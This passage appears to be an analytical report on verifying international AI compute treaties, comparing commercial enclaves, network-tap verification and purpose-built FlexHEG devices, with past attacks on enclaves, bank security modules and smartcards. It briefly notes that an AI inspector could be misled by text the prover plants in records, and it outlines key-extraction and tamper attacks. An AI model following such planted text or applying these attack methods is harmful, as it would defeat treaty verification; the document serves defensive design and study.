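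The same researchers expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be too weak. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is one reason they also propose five other kinds of verification, such as network monitors and whistleblower programs, that are meant to work without those features.

Ansari calls commercial attestation "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that could withstand attack by a state still needs research and development, in Ansari's view, as does using TEEs to attest to AI workloads for governance. Ansari's reasons include past attacks on SGX and the fact that Nvidia's confidential mode cannot cover several GPUs at once. Nvidia's newer systems encrypt the links between GPUs, which weakens the second reason, but they do not protect the host processor from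 physical attack.

Gloria Z's essay is more hopeful. It calls current TEEs "unacceptably vulnerable" for treaty use, but their security flaws "numerous and fixable". The patch record supports "fixable" for most flaws in firmware and microcode, but not for AMD's Milan processors or the memory encryption in servers already in use, where a fix would require new chips.

According to the essay, companies that sell private AI services will probably pay for much of the improvement because their customers also want proof of what a server is running, but these companies gain little from protecting against extreme adversaries. A treaty body would probably have to pay for that additional protection itself.

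An article in Lawfare takes the optimistic view that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. One side would run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result was genuine. A proof supplied by an enclave is only as reliable as the enclave's hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they rely on mathematics instead, but Gloria Z notes that they slow AI models by several orders of magnitude.

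Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would use special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, for private computations. Verification would no longer depend on the prover's commercial chips attesting to their own integrity.

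## Verification that survives the loss of individual enclaves

A treaty can tolerate broken enclaves if breaking them is not enough to hide a violation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system meant to work this way. It is the draft design in which the prover stores its network traffic so that the verifier can test it later. It relies on the covert-adversary model of the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Verification deters such a party when

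chance of detection × penalty > expected gain.

If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. If it would lose only 8, even certain detection would not deter it. That could happen with AI, because a state might value a large lead more than it fears sanctions. Verification can raise the chance of detection, but the penalty depends on what the other parties are willing to do.

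A covert adversary also has to escape notice every time it acts. To hide 1% of the work in a data center with 10,000 GPUs, a prover would have to extract keys from 13 servers. If inspectors had a 5% chance of noticing each extraction, their chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can pick n declared workloads at random and repeat them. If a fraction p of the declarations are false and every check works, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is

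1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows how this changes when checks can fail. In each row, 1% of the declarations are false and the verifier makes 300 checks.

| Reliability of the checks | Chance of catching at least one false declaration |
|---|---|
| Every check works | 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95% |
| The prover fools each check half the time, independently | 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78% |
| One shared flaw lets the prover fool every check | 0% |

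Doubling the number of checks to 600 makes up for independent failures and restores the 95% chance of detection. But if there is a 10% chance that the prover has a shared flaw, the chance of detection can't exceed 90%, however many checks are run.

Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed depends on the fraction of false declarations, not on how much computing the verifier monitors. But a treaty's limit may be an absolute amount of computation. In the 10,000-GPU example, 10²⁴ operations are about 0.3% of a year's capacity. If the prover hid them among declared workloads of equal size, about 1,000 checks over the year would give a 95% chance of detection. If it spread the same operations over ten such data centers, the fraction would fall to 0.03%, and the verifier would need about 10,000 checks in total for the same chance.

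### From network tap to verdict

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors that its own country made, because researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and succeeded only with very simple chips.

1. The request reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips over a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. Guards and sensors make sure the group has no other connection to the outside.

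2. A network tap, a device that the verifier supplies, copies the traffic on the cable and hashes it in small batches. The tap has fixed circuits and runs no software, which gives an attacker little to exploit. It signs the hashes and sends out nothing else.

3. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap has not leaked anything.

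4. The prover stores the traffic, along with a list describing what each part of it contains.

5. Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must put the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own data center, together with the details needed to repeat the computation.

6. The environment holds at least three separate computer clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it obeyed the treaty's rules.

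7. If the clusters agree, both sides receive the result, which contains as little information as possible. If they disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the parties investigate.

The prover cannot change its records after the second step, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. It does not know in advance which records the verifier will ask for. If it cannot produce matching data, it fails the check.

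A stolen attestation key does not help the prover much here. The prover can use it to sign a false report, but still has to produce traffic that matches the hashes from the verifier's tap, and a computation that reproduces that traffic.

Some parts between the devices have to satisfy both sides, and Cankaya uses simple optical components for these. A splitter, which copies a signal, can be two fused strands of glass that inspectors can examine under a microscope. A data diode lets light through in only one direction, so the verifier can send requests into the sealed environment without receiving anything back through that link.

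The prover might still worry that the tap hides stolen data in the timing or color of its light pulses. To guard against this, the prover can pass the signal through its own gateway, which converts the light to electricity and then back to light with new timing. Another splitter sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the verifier's device, which checks that the gateway has not changed the hashes.

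Disagreements between the clusters can also leak information. A dishonest verifier could make its cluster disagree on purpose, and each disagreement could reveal one bit of the prover's secrets. The parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to allow before they suspect the equipment.

The prover could also try to get data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But plain text could leave at about 125 characters per second, so the limit is much better at stopping the theft of a trained model than at stopping a few secret conversations with one.

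The design works better when AI models are answering requests than when they are being trained. In training, chips exchange far more data, so the verifier would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on much faster links. Baker and colleagues calculate that traffic of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so taps on those links would have to sample or process the data as it passed.

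### Repeating a computation on untrusted hardware

The check works only if an honest computation gives the same answer when it is repeated. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

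If the verifier accepts small differences, the prover could hide data in them. Cankaya instead proposes that the prover record everything that affects the rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. With this information, another kind of computer can imitate the original order of operations and get an identical result.

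Large models also need fast processors, which are too complex for either side to fully trust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer therefore has a commercial GPU do the computation. The trusted computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer that the prover declared, so even a GPU that the prover has tampered with cannot copy that answer. The trusted computer then compares the GPU's answer with the declared one.

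This leaves a possible gap, because the inputs come from the prover. A state with influence over the GPU's manufacturer could hide the false answer in the inputs and have the GPU read it from there. For some protection against tampered chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could require a version of the prover's code that runs on the verifier's own hardware, or emulate the prover's chips. One expert they interviewed warned that emulation would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the original chip, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

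Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed environment. Cankaya estimates the required computation based on zkLLM, which takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. But these systems work with whole numbers, and reproducing a GPU's rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

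### Several vendors, one weakness

Requiring processors from several vendors may do little to protect a treaty from shared flaws. TEE.fail showed that one kind of interposer worked against both Intel and AMD processors and also undermined Nvidia's attestation.

The failures differed in that the researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, so a verifier could still have learned from AMD's report which software a virtual machine had loaded. But they did take other keys from inside an AMD virtual machine. A treaty program would sign compute logs with a similar key, so the prover could extract it and forge the logs while the attestation remained valid.

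Even a modest chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of using several designs. In the earlier example of three designs, each with an independent 20% chance of being broken, a forger had a 0.8% chance of success. If half of each design's 20% risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the forger's chance rises to about 10%.

The sealed environment needs the same scrutiny. Cankaya says that its clusters should come from separate supply chains and share little code or design. They would still have some things in common, including the hash function. AMD's microcode signatures failed because of an insecure hash, and a similar mistake here would let the prover replace its stored records without any cluster detecting it. The taps could guard against this by using two unrelated hash functions.

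Baker and colleagues instead suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design for monitoring devices. Both sides would examine the design and take apart randomly chosen devices. One design would get more scrutiny than three, and each side could more easily confirm that the devices contain nothing extra. But a flaw that every reviewer missed would be in every device. A treaty could combine the approaches by publishing several independent designs and having outside experts attack each one.

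### Layers that fail for different reasons

Collecting different kinds of evidence protects better against shared flaws. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally detect any large violation by itself. The table shows what would happen to each layer if the prover had stolen every attestation key in its data centers. The last column lists weaknesses that the researchers identify.

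| Layer | After the theft of all attestation keys | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Fails | Untrusted suppliers; flaws that may require new chips |
| Network taps | Keeps working | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Keeps working | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Keeps working | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
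| Interviews with staff | Keeps working | Participants may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Keeps working | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three of the surviving layers each had an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But the three layers that depend on people could all fail for the same reason. A state could limit the secret to a small group of carefully chosen people, which would leave few potential whistleblowers, interviewees or sources for foreign spies. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI and 712 to Google's Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce how many people such projects need.

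One layer can also interfere with another. Confidential computing encrypts the data moving between chips, and a network tap can't analyze that data without the key. Baker and colleagues suggest either sharing keys with secured analysis machines or turning confidential computing off during normal operation. A treaty that relied on taps might therefore have to give up some of the protection enclaves provide.

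A layer is also only as strong as its weakest check, because a prover will attack whichever one is easiest to evade. The layer has to verify that declarations are true, that the declared work is legal, that declared data centers do no other work, and that no large data centers are hidden. To detect hidden data centers, Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory and count those already in use.

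Harack and colleagues also combine imperfect tools, but they would send sensitive computations to a data center that both sides have verified. Cankaya would put a sealed environment in every monitored data center, so the prover's data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would then have to guard many places instead of one, but a breach of a shared facility could expose the secrets of every country that uses it. Cankaya leaves open which risk governments would prefer.

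### When researchers publish a flaw mid-treaty

Vendors' patch records show that the parties to a treaty should expect new flaws while it is in force. Baker and colleagues list several responses: patch the machines, revoke affected keys, stop using the hardware, or rely on verification methods that don't involve it. The parties should agree in advance on the order of these responses and their deadlines, because once a flaw is public the prover has an interest in delaying.

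On the day a vulnerability is published, the verifier could stop treating attestations from the affected processors as evidence and increase its checks on stored traffic. Going from 300 checks to 3,000 would lower the smallest share of false declarations it could detect with 95% confidence from about 1% to 0.1%. The prover could keep its data centers running while it installed patches, which would make a strict rule easier to accept.

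Patched machines may also need new keys, in case someone stole the old ones. If the parties replaced all keys every 90 days, a stolen key would work for at most that long. This regular replacement, called key rotation, fails if the new key comes from the same secret as the old one. For example, anyone who has the root seed of an AMD Milan processor can also compute its later keys. Rotation also fails if the parties use the old key to authenticate the new one, because the thief can then authenticate a false replacement.

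Inspectors would therefore have to watch each machine generate its new key and record the public half in a register that ties it to a particular chip. A registered key still doesn't prove that the chip itself did the work, because the prover may have copied the key. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the private key as the main security problem in checking chips' locations remotely.

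The verifier could compare the register with evidence from the taps. If a report lists a workload on server 17, the matching traffic should have passed through the tap for that server's group. The verifier could also test a server's memory, as Cankaya suggests, by filling it with random data and asking for pieces of it without warning. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A slow answer would suggest that the data was somewhere else.

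New keys help little if the prover can extract them too, so guards have to control access to the servers from the moment the keys exist. In Cankaya's design, guards continuously monitor who enters, which devices those people touch, and the cables to the taps. The guards would not stop an attack that uses only software, so the processors also need current firmware.

The verifier should also review work from before the flaw became public, in case the prover already knew of it. This is possible if the traffic was stored. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data an AI model processes costs, for one month of storage, on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. Storing the data for a year would still cost only a fraction of a percent as much, although storing all the traffic between chips would cost far more.

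Requiring vendors to warn the verifier before a flaw becomes public creates a conflict of interest. If the verifier is a rival government, the details would give it a new way to attack the prover's machines. The vendor could instead tell both sides at the same time which processors are affected, without explaining how the attack works.

### False alarms

Technical faults can also make a check fail, so the prover may try to blame every failure on an accident. If it succeeds, the checks lose much of their deterrent effect. But if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, the treaty will probably collapse.

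The number of failures helps distinguish technical failures from deliberate ones. Suppose the verifier makes 1,000 checks a day, and one in 10,000 honest workloads fails for technical reasons. It will see about 37 failures a year. If the prover falsified 1% of its declarations, the verifier would see about ten failures a day. If the prover falsified only one in 10,000, the yearly total would double to about 73. The verifier could tell that something had changed, but not which failures were deliberate.

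The parties would therefore have to measure the normal failure rate before the treaty takes effect. Cankaya calls for tests to find the common causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure to determine whether a fault or cheating caused an alarm. Repeating a failed check would identify errors that happened during the check, but not an error in the original computation, because that error is part of the record.

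Baker and colleagues suggest how such a procedure could escalate. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or group of workers more closely. If that did not settle the question, it could ask for more detailed test results or for people to inspect the records directly. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover turn off some of its data centers during the investigation. Turning them off would stop any violation there, but a verifier could also abuse this power to slow down a rival.

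### Attacks rehearsed on replicas

A prover can build a copy of the whole verification system and practice attacking it in secret. If practice cut the risk of discovery from 5% to 0.1% per server, the chance of discovery over 13 servers would fall from 49% to about 1%. Cankaya acknowledges the problem but argues that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. That is reassuring only if the layers have different weaknesses, since the prover can rehearse an attack on a flaw the layers share.

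The verifier can make the copy less useful. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts of a verification system for outside review and keeping others secret. The verifier could also vary the equipment between sites without telling the prover which version each site has. Because the verifier can test old records with new software, the prover cannot rehearse against every test its records will face. The prover can still practice on the parts it can see, such as the taps and the building's physical defenses.

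### Early prototypes

Researchers have built and tested some of the parts. Cankaya cites NetWarden, a system that researchers at Rice University built on a programmable switch to filter hidden messages out of network traffic. A treaty would probably need fixed circuits that do the same job, and Cankaya says no one has built these yet. The engineering company Amodo Design has compared tap technologies and begun experiments on wiping the memory of AI servers. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

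Work on repeating computations is further along. In 2026, Cankaya used an emulator to reproduce the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is slow, and much larger models remain a challenge. Another method, DiFR, allows small numerical differences and uses statistics to check whether a model ran as claimed.

The last step is to judge whether the work was legal. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector for this step that used measurements such as power use and temperature to distinguish training from other work. Such inspectors would also have to avoid being misled by text that the prover plants in its records.

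Cankaya says that the system of taps and mutual checks still needs engineering tests and deliberate attacks by outside experts. In one proposed test, a team would try to run undeclared work on monitored machines and get the results out. Baker and colleagues recommend such testing after small pilot programs and before mass production, when correcting a design is still cheap.

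## Purpose-built secure hardware or commercial enclaves

Cankaya's network taps and sealed computer clusters let each side rely only on processors from its own country. Building a chip that both sides trust might be simpler. Chipmakers could harden their commercial enclaves, or governments could commission a device designed for treaties. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such a device, called FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA.

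### Hardening commercial enclaves

The most urgent repair is to make memory encryption prevent both repeated ciphertexts and replay of old data. The first SGX chips did both for a small region of memory, so the main obstacle is cost.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate part of that cost for Nvidia's H100. They consider AES-GCM, which detects altered data and, as long as no IV repeats, encrypts the same data differently each time. It takes about 75 operations per byte, so the share of the chip's arithmetic it would use is

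bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second).

Encrypting all traffic to the chip's own memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11%, and encrypting NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3%. Dedicated circuits could lower both figures. The estimate excludes the counters that detect replay, which need additional memory.

Closed design is another weakness that chipmakers could reduce. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small component that holds a chip's first secrets and checks the first firmware it loads. Outside cryptographers might have noticed AMD's firmware-signing mistake on Milan if the design had been published. But StackWarp and Downfall exploited circuits elsewhere in the processor, which would stay closed even if the root of trust were open.

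In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that commercial designs will be good enough. Chipmakers rush to release products before their competitors, and most buyers cannot judge a chip's security. A slower, open process with expert review could probably produce much more secure chips.

Years of attacks by outside experts would help too, but AI chips become obsolete quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Testing a whole processor for several years before approving it would use up much of its useful life. A small security component that stays the same from one AI chip to the next could be tested for that long without this loss, which is one of the best arguments for a dedicated device.

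### How FlexHEG would work

A FlexHEG device is a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip, the chip's memory, and a small computer, called a guarantee processor, that monitors the chip. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the device pass through the guarantee processor. It encrypts outgoing data and can sign a statement about the chip's work, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations.

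When many chips work together, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. In the FlexHEG design, each message carries a separate count for every device that contributed. A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The verifier could receive a signed statement that the total is below the limit without learning anything else about the model.

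A mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's walls detects intrusion, because cutting it changes its electrical properties. The device then wipes its secrets, including its signing key, and can also permanently disable the AI chip. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Alternatively, the device could derive its key from the mesh itself, so that drilling through the wall would destroy the key even without a battery. But this takes seconds, which may be too slow against some attacks, and the key is still exposed inside the device while in use.

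Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification, since a state that breaks the seals openly has already abandoned the agreement. Automatic disablement matters if the chips must stay restricted even after their owner has rejected the rules.

### FlexHEG against the known attacks

The separate guarantee processor avoids many of the weaknesses of commercial enclaves. The prover's operating system doesn't manage its memory or interrupt it, so the prover can't trace its page accesses or single-step it in the usual ways. The prover's programs don't run on it, so they can't read leftover data from its caches and buffers. It can also be slower and simpler than a server processor, with fewer of the shortcuts that caused leaks such as Foreshadow. Its cryptographic code would still have to run in constant time.

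Interposers fail because the memory is inside the enclosure, so an attacker has to get through the wall before attaching anything to the memory bus. Petrie and Aarne propose defending against voltage attacks with sensors for voltage, temperature, radiation and laser light. They also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. The processors would need separate power supplies, or one voltage drop could disturb all three.

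FlexHEG could also shorten how long machines run with known flaws. The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months, whereas Intel's default gives unpatched machines 12 months. A set number of states would have to sign each update, so if enough refused, they could shut down a rival's data centers. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic mode that nobody could revoke, but the other states could not patch a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

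### What FlexHEG's designers concede

Petrie and Aarne write that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure, perhaps relying on locks, seals and cameras, and say that strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose keeping a register of devices and inspecting a random selection for signs of tampering. Each device would also log when its power went off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps.

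AI chips are difficult to seal in an enclosure. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the wall, and any opening may also admit a probe. The chips also break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. If nobody may open an enclosure for repairs, it needs spare chips inside. A larger enclosure has more room for spares, but one successful break-in then exposes more chips.

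Ansari points out that putting all the protection in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through that processor. In April 2026, Ansari still considered the design technically plausible but said it had no working prototype. A simpler FlexHEG prototype that measures power use does exist.

The designers wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that building the technology into AI chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started in late 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding devices to existing servers could take two to four years if all went well.

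### Security modules and smartcards

Banks already use sealed devices to protect secret keys. One of these, the IBM 4758, held keys from which banks calculated their customers' PINs, and it had the highest commercial security rating, FIPS 140-1 Level 4. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond extracted its keys without attacking the enclosure, using only commands that its banking software accepted.

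The software would release a strong key only encrypted under another strong key. A strong key had two different halves, each an ordinary 56-bit DES key. A key with identical halves was only as strong as one of them. The software checked for these weak keys, but it also let users swap halves between keys. From the weak keys AA and BB, an attacker could make AB, which the software treated as strong. The attacker could then have the module release the bank's keys encrypted under AB, and work out A and B later.

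The researchers' $995 circuit board would have taken 34.6 years on average to find a single DES key. But they had the module create 2¹⁴ (16,384) related keys, and finding any one of these revealed all the others. This raised the chance that a guess was right from 1 in 2⁵⁶ to 1 in 2⁴², which gave the board an even chance of finding a key within 25.4 hours. The attack needed two such searches and a single 10-minute session with the module.

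A dishonest insider acting alone could extract a 3DES key from an IBM 4758. IBM changed the device's commands in February 2002, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*.

A guarantee processor would also accept commands, such as new rules, updates and requests for signed statements. Commands that are safe individually might be unsafe in combination. FlexHEG's flexibility adds to this problem, because every new kind of rule creates more combinations to check. A treaty device that did one fixed job would be easier to secure.

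Other attackers have gone through the physical defenses. In 2010, the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky broke an Infineon chip used in TPMs. IEEE Spectrum describes how he dissolved the outer shell with acid, removed layers of protective mesh and tapped the chip's internal communications. The secrets he found there were unencrypted, but he still had to avoid traps in the chip's software (Associated Press, 2010).

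Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip took six months according to IEEE Spectrum, or about nine according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). It required a focused ion beam workstation (*Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip*, Redmond Magazine, 2010). CBS News reported that Tarnovsky said the technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design. A state could likewise spend months developing an attack on spare FlexHEG devices, then repeat it much faster on declared ones.

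Attackers can also disable the self-destruct mechanism first. *Tamper Resistance*, an older study of smartcards, describes chips that needed a higher voltage to erase their memory. An attacker who destroyed the components that supplied this voltage could study the chip without risk of erasing its memory. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the wipe independently.

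Certification did not catch a much simpler error in a later family of Infineon chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a side-channel attack on the chip inside the YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. The chip's ECDSA code did not run in constant time. According to the security laboratory NinjaLab, this flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that Infineon patched the flaw and that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe. If the design had been published, anyone could have checked it for this error, although publication doesn't guarantee that someone will.

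Dedicated hardware may still be better than a commercial enclave, despite these cases. Tarnovsky needed months of work and a specialized laboratory, whereas WireTap took less than 45 minutes per machine with secondhand parts. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011) notes that invasive attacks also leave traces or destroy the chip. This helps an inspector detect tampering. The weak points were the commands and the cryptographic code, and a treaty body can test both before it builds anything.

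Good protection also takes up space on the chip. An alternative to FlexHEG would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari judges from experience with smartcards and payment terminals that each block would probably need more transistors than that to include constant-time cryptography and glitch detectors.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

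Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem with much simpler computers. An inspector can check whether a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that this device doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light to turn green. Whichever side supplies the device, the other will suspect it. Letting the inspector take it apart after the measurement would settle the inspector's doubts, but it might reveal the host's secrets.

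One solution is for the host and inspector to build several identical devices together. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes others away to examine. The host can keep the used device but could not have known in advance which one to rig. Britain and Norway jointly developed an information barrier in the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007. They also rehearsed an inspection in which Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host.

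Moritz Kütt, Malte Göttsche and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier from open-source hardware. Kütt and Glaser then built a version around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. Nobody making the chips at the time could have known they would one day be used to check warheads, so they are very unlikely to contain a hidden function aimed at that use. Their circuits are also large enough to inspect with a microscope.

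This approach works because comparing radiation counts takes very little computing. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. A guarantee processor falls between them. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat a sample of the AI chip's work, which would take about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. A processor that powerful would be far harder to inspect than a 6502. It would also spend years in the prover's building, whereas an information barrier needs to work only briefly, while both sides watch.

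Inspectors' experience with seals is also discouraging. Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested many kinds of tamper-indicating seals and found that one practiced person with simple tools could typically open a seal within minutes without leaving any sign that the usual inspection would notice.

Petrie and Aarne reply that doing this to a large fraction of a data center's chips without detection would still be difficult. But a prover may not need that many. In the earlier example, hiding 1% of 10,000 GPUs meant tampering with 13 servers, which would take about an hour to open at five minutes per seal, so cameras and guards would have to provide most of the protection.

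### Doing without a shared chip

The main argument for Cankaya's approach is that it avoids the double demand, because each side uses computers it already trusts. The parties could also start sooner, because they would not have to agree on a chip design first.

The main arguments against it are that equipping and guarding every monitored data center would be expensive and that covering training is difficult. The parties also need to trust some shared objects, such as the optical splitters and the walls of the sealed room, but these are far easier to examine than a processor.

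Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise in which two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which locks if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc would also build one of two nested enclosures. Backdoors would work only if the blocs colluded, but either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor produce a different output. Aarne and Petrie suggest this design might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% of the chip's cost to about 10%.

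The table compares how the three approaches handle the main kinds of attack.

| Attack | Hardened commercial enclave | FlexHEG | No shared chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page tracing and single-stepping | Still possible if the host manages memory and interrupts | Host does not control the guarantee processor | Each side runs its own checks |
| Leaks from shared caches and buffers | Fewer, if chipmakers separate these parts | Prover's programs do not run on the guarantee processor | Each side has its own cluster |
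| Interposers on the memory bus | Blocked only by fresh encryption and replay detection | Attacker must first get through the enclosure | A stolen key cannot produce matching traffic |
| Voltage faults | Detectors may miss some | Sensors and repeated computation, both untested | Other clusters repeat the work |
| Changes made at the factory | Hard to detect in a closed design | Open design and sampling reduce the risk | A rigged cluster disagrees with the others |
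| Long physical access | Prover can work unobserved | Depends on the enclosure and inspections | Guards must protect taps and sealed rooms |

FlexHEG is the strongest design on paper, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Commercial enclaves look worse partly because researchers have attacked them for a decade. Cankaya's approach is also untested as a whole, though it depends less on any single component. Petrie and Aarne think treaties could use commercial enclaves until dedicated devices exist, if they are backed by tamper evidence, intelligence gathering and extra sensors.

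### What new silicon can and cannot remove

New chips can avoid shared caches, repeating ciphertexts and secret designs. Vendors made these engineering choices to save money, gain speed or protect their own technology.

Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would station observers from each bloc at the factories, send chips to randomly chosen test centers and closely examine about one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but with 100 altered devices the chance would be only about 10%. The examiners would also have to recognize the alteration. A state that wanted to steal one model might need to alter only one device, so Aarne and Petrie would assign devices to customers at random to prevent an attacker from arranging to receive the altered ones.

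Openness also helps less with the enclosure than with the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct, but they have no comparable method for a wall or a sensor. A state that helped design the enclosure might leave it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser, for example. Aarne and Petrie recommend that rival states design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other.

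The prover's physical possession of the chips is the hardest problem to solve. A better enclosure makes each attack slower, more expensive and more likely to leave marks, but the prover can still practice on spare devices. To keep spares scarce, the treaty could require manufacturers to account for every device they make and destroy the failed ones under supervision. Inspectors would still have to visit often enough to find a damaged enclosure before the prover could replace it or explain it away.
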